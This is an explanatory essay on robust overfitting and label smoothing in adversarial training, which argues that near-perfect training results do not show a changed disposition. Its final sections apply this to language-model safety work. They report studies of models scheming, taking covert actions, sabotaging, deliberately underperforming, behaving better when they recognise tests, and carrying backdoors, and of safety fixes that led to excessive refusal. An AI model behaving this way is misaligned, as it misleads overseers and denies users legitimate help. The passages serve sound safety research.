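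| Change to PGD-AT | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy, PGD | Robust test accuracy, A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Easiest 10,000 images removed | 87.27% | – | 49.71% |
| Hardest 10,000 images removed | 84.70% | – | 53.36% |
| Hardest 5,000 images removed | 86.44% | 56.18% | 52.56% |
| Equal label smoothing | 86.96% | 57.20% | 51.99% |
| Label smoothing in proportion to difficulty | 87.13% | 58.43% | 54.03% |

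Removing the hardest 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set, raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Removing the easiest 10,000 hardly affected clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points. The hard images therefore contribute mainly to clean accuracy, while the easy images contribute to robustness even though the network fits them early and classifies them confidently.

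Whether removing 5,000 hard images helps depends on the attack used to measure robustness. Robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points under A³ but fell by 0.3 under PGD. Similarly, in Dong and colleagues' results, co-teaching's best checkpoint was 1.4 points worse than PGD-AT under ten-step PGD but 1.9 points better under AutoAttack. A³ and AutoAttack are stronger attacks than PGD and so the better guides, although the PGD results alone would suggest that leaving out hard images doesn't help.

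On SVHN, PGD overstated the benefit of smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty. Robust accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³. Lee and colleagues compare this to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing an attack towards the perturbations that would fool the network.

The figures in the table appear to come from best checkpoints, which Lee and colleagues used in a related series of runs, so they show how removal affects the peak. To measure the decline, we can use the final checkpoints that Lee and colleagues report for networks trained without the hardest 5,000 images from the start. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 48.81%, compared with 46.07% for a network trained on all the images. The gain is slightly less than half of the gap between 46.07% and the 51.80% in the table. With TRADES, removal raised the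 final figure from 46.69% to 48.78%, only about a quarter of the way to its best checkpoint of 54.08%. These fractions are rough because the runs may differ in length.

Images outside the hardest tenth of the training set must therefore also contribute to the decline, which agrees with the evidence that tens of thousands of training images reach a small loss after the learning rate falls.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a network on the 10,000 hardest images plus 10,000 random ones until the learning rate fell, which is when late fitting begins, then continued with different subsets. Robust test accuracy fell if the hardest images stayed in the training set and rose if training continued on the random images alone. The networks were trained identically until the learning rate fell, so the difference must come from what they trained on afterwards. This is strong evidence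 that fitting hard images can cause a decline, but half of this training set was unusually hard, so the effect is probably larger than on the full dataset.

Part of the gain from removal may also come from changing the mix of classes. Because the hardest images come mostly from a few animal classes, removing them leaves a training set with a larger share of vehicles. For TRADES, removing the hardest tenth of all images raised robust accuracy under A³ from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the hardest tenth of each class raised it only to 54.22%. Lee and colleagues conclude that balancing the classes makes removal less effective. The gain may be smaller because balanced removal keeps some hard cat images and discards some fairly easy truck images, but the evidence for removal is still weaker when the class mix stays constant.

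### Softening labels in proportion to difficulty

Removing images requires a cut-off between helpful and harmful ones. Lee and colleagues found that the best cut-off was at about 20% of the images for a perturbation budget of 8/255 but changed with the budget. To avoid choosing a cut-off, they use difficulty-proportional label smoothing, which keeps every image but gives harder images less confident labels.

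The program counts how often the network misclassifies each clean training image during the first 90 epochs and rescales the counts so that the easiest image has $s=0$ and the hardest has $s=1$. From then on, the target probability for the labelled class is

$$1-(1-\lambda)\,s,$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. Suppose the counts range from 0 to 90 and the network has misclassified a certain picture of a cat 72 times, so $s=0.8$. With λ = 0.5, the target for "cat" is 0.6 and each of the other nine classes gets about 0.044. An image that the network has always classified correctly keeps its one-hot label.

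Equal smoothing is a useful control because both methods soften the labels by the same amount overall, giving the labelled class an average target of about 0.9. Equal smoothing raised robust accuracy under A³ by only 0.2 points, whereas smoothing in proportion to difficulty raised it by 2.2, so the benefit evidently comes from how the softening is distributed across images. This is better evidence than temporal ensembling provides that confident labels on hard images do harm, because the targets here are fixed and simple.

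Robustness does not seem to require the labels of the hardest images. At λ = 0.1, the hardest image gets a target of 0.1 for every class, so the target contains no information about its label. Robust accuracy was still 53.92%, well above the baseline, although clean accuracy dropped to 85.20%. Robust accuracy was highest at λ = 0.3, where it reached 54.29%.

The learning curves also changed as the memorization account predicts. The network fitted fewer of the hardest 10,000 training images, and its robust test accuracy was higher during the same period. Robust accuracy rose by 1.0 points on the five easier classes and by 3.5 points on the five harder ones, from 35.98% to 39.44%, even though the method weakens the labels of images from the harder classes most.

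### The decline and the ceiling

Preventing the late fitting removes most of the decline but raises the peak only slightly. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, self-adaptive training removed 92% of the decline and distillation with weight averaging removed 90%, but their best checkpoints were only 2.5 and 2.7 points above PGD-AT's. Even the most accurate checkpoint, at 50.59%, misclassified almost half of the new images under attack.

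Splitting the robust error into natural and boundary error shows where the rest of the problem lies.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, best checkpoint | 16.3% | 36.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD-AT, final checkpoint | 15.2% | 43.0% | 58.2% |
| Temporal ensembling, final checkpoint | 17.2% | 33.2% | 50.4% |

Temporal ensembling reduces the boundary error at the end of training by about 10 points, but an attack can still change the network's answer on a third of all new images. Most of this remaining error can't come from the late fitting, because it is already present at the best checkpoint, when the late fitting has barely begun and the network still misclassifies many attacked training images.

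Lee and colleagues found that softening the labels of hard images earlier in training did not raise the peak further. Softening from epoch 90 gave 54.03%, while restarting training from scratch with the same difficulty scores, and therefore with soft labels throughout, gave 53.69%. If hard images held the peak down from the beginning of training, before the decline starts, early softening should have raised it more than late softening. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it makes a large gain from earlier softening unlikely.

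The small gain in the peak may not come entirely from preventing memorization, either. Robust overfitting is much weaker at a budget of 2/255 than at 8/255, so a remedy for memorization should help less there. Removing the hardest tenth of the images no longer helped at 2/255, and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 83.04% to 82.70%. Smoothing in proportion to difficulty still raised it by 1.5 points, to 84.51%, compared with 2.2 points at 8/255. Soft targets probably have some general benefit beyond their effect on late fitting.

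A remedy usually adds less when training already uses another one. With TRADES, difficulty-proportional smoothing raised accuracy under A³ by 1.1 points on its own, but by only 0.6 points, to 56.09%, when training already used adversarial weight perturbation. This would be expected if both methods mainly prevent the same late fitting.

Weight averaging combined better with difficulty-proportional smoothing. Adding it to PGD-AT with this smoothing raised robust accuracy from 53.98% to 55.91%. Earlier work on data augmentation found that averaging helps when robust accuracy stays steady between training steps, and the smoothing keeps it steady. If robust accuracy is falling, the average includes weights that are getting worse.

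For this network, remedies that use only the original 50,000 training images raise robust accuracy under A³ from about 52% to about 56%. Memorization late in training is a good explanation for the decline from the peak, but something else must explain most of the limit on robust accuracy.

### More training data

A shortage of data is the most obvious candidate. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analyzed a simple artificial dataset. They proved that a single example can be enough to classify new clean inputs accurately, while robust classification needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

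A small calculation shows why. Suppose each image has 3,072 values. One class adds a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s to these values, and the other class adds the reverse pattern. Each value also has random noise with a standard deviation of 3. A classifier learns one weight per value by averaging the training images of one class. To classify an image, it multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

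| Number of training images averaged | Average score of a new clean image | Most that an attack of size 0.5 can subtract | Score left under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | about 3,900 | about −800 |
| 9 | 3,072 | about 1,800 | about 1,300 |

A positive score means that the answer is correct. Noise in the new image shifts the score by about 530 in the first row and 240 in the second, so clean images are almost always classified correctly in both. With one training image, the weights contain that image's noise as well as the class pattern. This training noise doesn't affect the average score, but an attacker can exploit every weight, including those that are large only because of the noise. Averaging nine images cancels much of the noise, so the attacker has less of it to exploit.

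More images also make memorization harder in a deep network. The stored exceptions that Li and Li describe take more parameters with every added image, while the network has to learn shared features only once. If the total amount of training stays the same, the network also trains on each image fewer times, so it has less opportunity to fit that image's peculiarities. For example, training for 200 epochs on 50,000 images uses each image 200 times, but spreading the same ten million training examples over a million images uses each one only ten times.

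Liu and colleagues took a 34-layer Wide ResNet that had already undergone adversarial training and continued training it with additional data. Its robust test accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.01% to 54.11% after one epoch and to 55.49% after five. Performance then began to fall, so the network could still overfit despite the extra data. When they also gave hard images less weight and penalized changes in prediction under attack, accuracy after five epochs reached 56.99%, 1.5 percentage points higher than with the extra data alone.

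Generated images are an easier way to get more data. Lee and colleagues used a million images from a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by gradually removing noise. A WRN-28-10 trained with these images reached 57.26% accuracy under A³, compared with 54.08% for TRADES on the original images alone. Adding difficulty-proportional smoothing raised accuracy to 57.81%. This gain of 0.6 points was smaller than the 1.1 points smoothing added without the generated images, which suggests that the additional images had already prevented some of the harmful fitting. Softening only the labels of the generated images added 0.4 points, compared with 0.1 for softening only those of the originals, so fitting hard generated images can evidently be harmful too.

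Larger networks and many more generated images have raised the best robust accuracy much further. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reported 66.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reported 70.7% with images from a better generator. It also found that the gap between the best and final checkpoints shrank as the number of generated images grew. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported about 74%, a record at the time.

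These gains are several times larger than those from preventing late fitting on the original images. The gains don't isolate the effect of data, because the networks were also larger and trained for longer. But Gowal and colleagues trained their generators only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the 50,000 original images must contain more information about robust classification than PGD-AT extracts. The training method and the size of the network therefore set the ceiling near 50%, and the dataset allows considerably more.

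Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the limit of this approach. They fitted curves to the results of networks of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, and the curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. In a small test, people's accuracy on the attacked images also seemed to level off near 90%, because some perturbations had changed an image so much that its original label was no longer correct. Dong and colleagues' objection to one-hot labels is literally true of those few images, and more training data would not correct their labels.

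## Correcting known failures and changing a disposition

Preventing late fitting and adding training data both raise robust test accuracy, but robust training accuracy can come close to 100% without either. By the end of a long PGD-AT run, the attack can make the network misclassify almost none of the training images. The network's developers could fairly claim to have corrected nearly every failure they had found. Saying they had changed the network's disposition would be a stronger claim, because a disposition is how a system would behave across a range of conditions, including ones never tried.

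### Four levels of correction

A disposition concerns a range of conditions, so we must state the range before we can test a claim about the disposition. A correction to an image classifier $f$ can hold over four ranges.

| What the correction covers | Condition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbed image | $f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i$ for one saved perturbation $\delta_i$ | Show the network the saved image again |
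| Every perturbation of one training image | $f(x_i+\delta)=y_i$ for every $\delta$ within the budget | Attack the training image afresh (robust training accuracy) |
| Perturbations of new images | $f(x+\delta)=y$ for every $\delta$ within the budget, for images outside the training set | Attack test images (robust test accuracy) |
| New kinds of perturbation | $f(x')=y$ for every $x'$ in a set $C(x)$ that no training attack used | Attack test images in a different way |

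Adversarial training generates a new perturbed version of each image every epoch, so the network doesn't just learn to classify a single one. In 200 epochs, it trains on about 200 points in the box around each CIFAR-10 image, whereas the box has $2^{3072}$ corners. A new attack will almost certainly end at a point the network hasn't trained on, yet the network nearly always classifies it correctly. As far as PGD attacks can test, the network has generalized from the points it trained on to the whole box.

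Even this much can fail after training against a one-step attack, as catastrophic overfitting shows.

With PGD-AT, the correction carries over completely to some new images but not at all to many others. Against Li and Li's widest network, the attack failed on nearly all training images, but on only 58% of the test images that the network labelled correctly without an attack.

### Robustness to new kinds of perturbation

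Researchers used to test most defences only against attacks that limit the size of changes to an image. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, assembled a more varied set of attacks, four of them new. They found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

A perturbation is newer to a network the further it goes outside the region used in training. Suppose a network has trained on CIFAR-10 with the usual box, which lets each colour value change by up to 8/255, and an attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker can stay well inside the box by spreading the budget evenly over all 3,072 values, which changes each by about 2.3/255, or go outside it by concentrating the budget on 100 values, which changes each by about 13/255. An $\ell_2$ attack is therefore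 only partly new to this network. An attack that shifts parts of the image slightly is newer, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which is far outside the box.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues studied 12 attacks, nine of which are not defined by simple size limits of this sort. They describe adversarial training as generalizing poorly to unseen attacks. When they trained an $\ell_2$-trained network further on a spatial attack alone, it lost some robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks. This suggests that the two corrections were partly separate, though further training can also erode what a network had learned well.

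Dai and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse one attack can be than another. A network gives each class a score before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each of $n$ sample images, take the greatest distance that the first attack can move these scores, and call the average of these distances $s_1$. Let $s_2$ be the same average for the second attack. If $\mathcal L_1$ and $\mathcal L_2$ are the expected losses under the two attacks, then with high probability

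$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le M\,(s_1+s_2)+D.$$

$M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as $n$ grows. If neither attack can change the scores much, a network that withstands one will do nearly as well against the other. Dai and colleagues therefore penalized changes in the scores under the training attack, which significantly improved robustness to the unseen spatial attack.

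The theorem doesn't guarantee such an improvement, because $s_2$ concerns the unseen attack, which training never measures. The sample must also consist of images that the network hasn't trained on. Otherwise, the sum could be small even if the network's scores were steady only around its training images.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports more favourable results from a much larger set of networks. It fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks on six small datasets, using only attacks that change each colour value by at most 4/255. It then measured accuracy on clean images, the same type of attack, $\ell_1$ attacks, $\ell_2$ attacks, and common corruptions such as snow, blur and compression. On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best network was more than 80% accurate under all five conditions.

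The table gives the results by network size. Each average is the network's total score divided by 30, the number of combinations of dataset and condition. The correlation is 1 if the networks rank in the same order under every condition.

| Parameters | Average accuracy of the top-ranked network | Average rank correlation between conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 80–90 million | 66% | 0.85 |
| 25–30 million | 55% | 0.68 |
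| 5–10 million | 53% | 0.61 |

Large networks that did well under one condition usually did well under the others, while the robustness of small networks was more specific to the type of perturbation.

These figures probably overstate how far the correction carries over. The averages include clean images and the type of attack used in training, and a correlation between ranks doesn't show how accurate the networks were. The study also didn't include networks fine-tuned without attacks, so some of the robustness to snow or blur may come from pre-training. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) makes the bleaker claim that adversarial training is effective only against the attacks it uses, but the paper promotes a competing defence.

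### The argument from equal training records

The case against relying on the training record has three premises:

1. Adversarial training brings the rate of found failures on the training images close to zero.
2. A network can reach the same rate by memorizing its training images.
3. A network that memorizes its training images may still fail on most attacked new images.

Finding almost no failures doesn't by itself show that training has changed how the network would respond to attacks on new images.

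The most disputable premise is that memorization can produce the same success rate. Dong and colleagues' results support it, since their networks reached almost the same robust training accuracy with random labels as with true ones. But networks trained on the two kinds of labels gave different answers to the same images, so one could object that only their success rates matched.

Li and Li's classifier with stored exceptions answers this objection because it has the same outputs as a truly robust classifier around the training images. It is a mathematical construction that nobody has obtained by training, though Dong and colleagues did train their networks. The two results together make the premise plausible, but they don't show how much of a trained network's performance comes from memorization.

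By Bayes' rule, the record doesn't favor either explanation if both make it equally likely. Suppose we think there is a 60% chance that a network relies on robust features and a 40% chance that it has memorized its training images. If either kind of network would almost certainly reach 99% robust training accuracy, observing 99% leaves the chances at about 60% and 40%.

The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about intelligence in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and replies by looking up a continuation. Because it has an entry for everything a tester could type, it could pass any conversational test of that length, but Block argued that it would not be intelligent. Memorization is easier to detect in a network that has memorized its training images, because the network can be tested on images it has not stored.

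The record is weak evidence of a changed disposition, but the disposition may still have changed. Adversarially trained networks classify about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and stored exceptions can't explain this because those images lie too far from the training images. Robust test accuracy also rises with more training data, and Lee and colleagues note that extra data improves generalization more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. If the network only stored exceptions, extra images would help little until the boxes around them covered much of the region where new images occur.

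Adversarial training therefore changes the network's disposition, but only partly. The evidence for this comes from images outside the training set, so it is consistent with the argument about the training record.

### Why a leave-out test separates the cases

We can use the adversarial version of Feldman's score, $r_{\text{in}}-r_{\text{out}}$, to test whether a correction depends on a particular training image. $r_{\text{in}}$ is the probability that a network trained with the image classifies it correctly under attack, and $r_{\text{out}}$ is the same probability for a network trained without it.

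| How the network fits the image | $r_{\text{in}}$ | $r_{\text{out}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Through features it shares with other images | Near 1 | High |
| By memorizing it | Near 1 | Near 0 |

Robust training accuracy measures only the average of $r_{\text{in}}$, which is near 1 in both rows, although the values of $r_{\text{out}}$ are far apart. Reducing the training error further would push both $r_{\text{in}}$ values closer to 1 without separating them.

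Suppose a network that relies on robust features has a 50% chance of withstanding an attack on a left-out image, and a memorizing network has a 1% chance. If we start from the same 60% chance of robust features and 40% chance of memorization as before, one success raises the chance of robust features to about 99%. One failure lowers it only to about 43%, because a network with robust features also fails half the time. So one success is strong evidence of robust features, but strong evidence of memorization requires failures on many images.

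Training error can fall while results on new images get worse, as happens during robust overfitting. Lee and colleagues found a difference between easy and hard images by leaving images out of training. Training error alone would not have shown this difference, because a network can fit both kinds.

Even when $r_{\text{out}}$ is low, the network may have learned something general from the image, because an atypical image may help it recognize others of the same kind. We would check this by testing the network on similar new images, as Xu and colleagues did when they found a benefit for clean accuracy but not for robust accuracy.

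The cases we hold out of training have to match the claim we are testing. Holding out images lets us test whether robustness extends to new images under the same attack. To test robustness to new kinds of perturbation, we have to hold out a whole kind of attack. If we use the held-out cases to choose between networks, they no longer provide an independent test of the network we choose.

### How far the argument applies to language models

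A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. After the main training, developers usually give the model safety training to reduce failures such as deceiving users or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Much as in adversarial training, they look for failures, train the model against them and measure how often the failures still occur.

The comparison between language models and image classifiers has limits. A language model trains on most of its text only a few times, whereas a network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs trains on every image 200 times. An attacker can also reword a prompt, put it into a story or invent a new situation, so there is no fixed perturbation region around a prompt and no direct counterpart to the perturbation budget or the distances between images. Applying the findings on robust overfitting to language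 models is therefore an argument by analogy.

The argument about training records does not depend on these details. It applies whenever two models can pass the same known tests and still behave differently elsewhere. Experiments on language models are needed to find out how often this happens with safety training and how well such training carries over to new cases.

### Transfer to new tests of the same failure

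In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the agents received scores on three to five benchmarks but never saw the test examples. Chen and colleagues also withheld another benchmark that tested the same failure in a different setting.

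For all ten failures, the method with the best score also improved the model's behaviour on the held-out benchmark. These methods also reduced the failure in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool in which a second AI model invents new situations and talks to the tested model over several turns.

These results support transfer within a limited range. Chen and colleagues chose held-out tests in which the failure arises in the same way. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, count as different mechanisms, and a fix for one need not work for the other. They also used the held-out benchmark to choose which methods to audit, so the Petri results are a more independent test of those methods. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but only by training those models in the same way. This shows that the methods can be reused, but not that a correction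 made to one model extends to new cases.

Transfer largely disappeared when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark used in the search. It closed 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third, where the figure was −11.9%.

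They repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Each of three teams of eight agents worked on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. But on benchmarks that a team hadn't used, the winning methods changed the average score by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

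The agents had found methods that suited one kind of test. The models had not memorized the benchmark examples, because neither the models nor the agents had seen those examples. The result is more like a classifier that withstands only the type of perturbation used in training. In both cases, varying the tests used for training or selection makes a narrow solution less likely to succeed.

A correction can also generalize too far, so that the model refuses harmless requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. Some trained models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests. A model that refuses nearly everything would do well on new jailbreak tests, but its disposition has not changed in the way its developers wanted. A leave-out test therefore needs harmless cases as well as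 harmful ones.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Chen and colleagues also ran some searches that accepted only unusual methods and compared the winners with those of ordinary searches. For power seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the model trained with the unusual method behaved far more safely in the audits. For flattery, the unusual method had the higher benchmark score but did worse in the audits, and its model was barely safer than the untrained one. Each comparison rests on very few runs, so it shows that benchmark and audit results can differ in this way, but not how often they do.

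For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the benchmark ranking. The audits score misbehaviour from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Position in the benchmark ranking | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (among the lowest benchmark scores) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
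| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Better benchmark scores went with much safer behaviour in the audits up to the middle of the ranking, but made little difference above it. The pattern resembles adversarial training, where further progress on the training images eventually stops helping on new ones. But the audit results level off without clearly declining, since the difference between 5.4 and 5.7 is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or that models this small can't become much safer with so little training. With only four methods per failure, they also can't rule out slow continued improvement.

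### Transfer to different kinds of misbehaviour

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), conducted with OpenAI, tested a wider kind of transfer. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to apply written rules against deceptive and covert actions. Training covered one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules. The 26 evaluations also covered sabotage, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and deliberately doing badly on tests.

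The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is strong evidence that training on one kind of failure can reduce others. But some serious cases remained, and in a few of them the models misrepresented the rules or made up new ones.

The models' ability to recognize tests makes the result harder to interpret. After training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. The researchers altered o3's reasoning about being evaluated and found that such reasoning makes covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore occur only when the model believes it is being tested.

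If the rates of stated awareness and covert action come from the same tests, o3's remarks about being evaluated could explain at most roughly 4.5 of the 12.6 points by which its covert actions fell, and o4-mini's could explain at most 5.5 of 8.4 points. But a model might recognize a test without mentioning it, so the rest of the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that it would behave differently outside tests.

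A model's ability to recognize tests poses a different problem from memorization. A language model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every leave-out test and still misbehave in use, whereas a classifier that has memorized its training images will fail whenever someone tries it on new ones. Apollo Research describes the removal of scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) and better concealment of it as "two superficially identical outcomes". A leave-out test can distinguish these outcomes only if the model can't tell the test from ordinary use.

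Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors deliberately planted in language models could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In a related experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. This also made the model much more likely to take covert actions unrelated to that goal, so harmful training can spread beyond its original cases too. Anti-scheming training then suppressed most of the sabotage, but further probing still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue that goal.

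The improvement mostly lasted through later training on other skills such as coding. In o4-mini, the rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, far below the original 8.7%, though the model began to treat the rules slightly more like suggestions. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would last through extensive later training.

In July 2026, Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which examines why visible misbehaviour is becoming rarer in the most capable models. The models might be better aligned, or they might have become better at doing whatever they believe will earn a high score. The paper reports that the reinforcement learning used to train production models increases this kind of reward-seeking.
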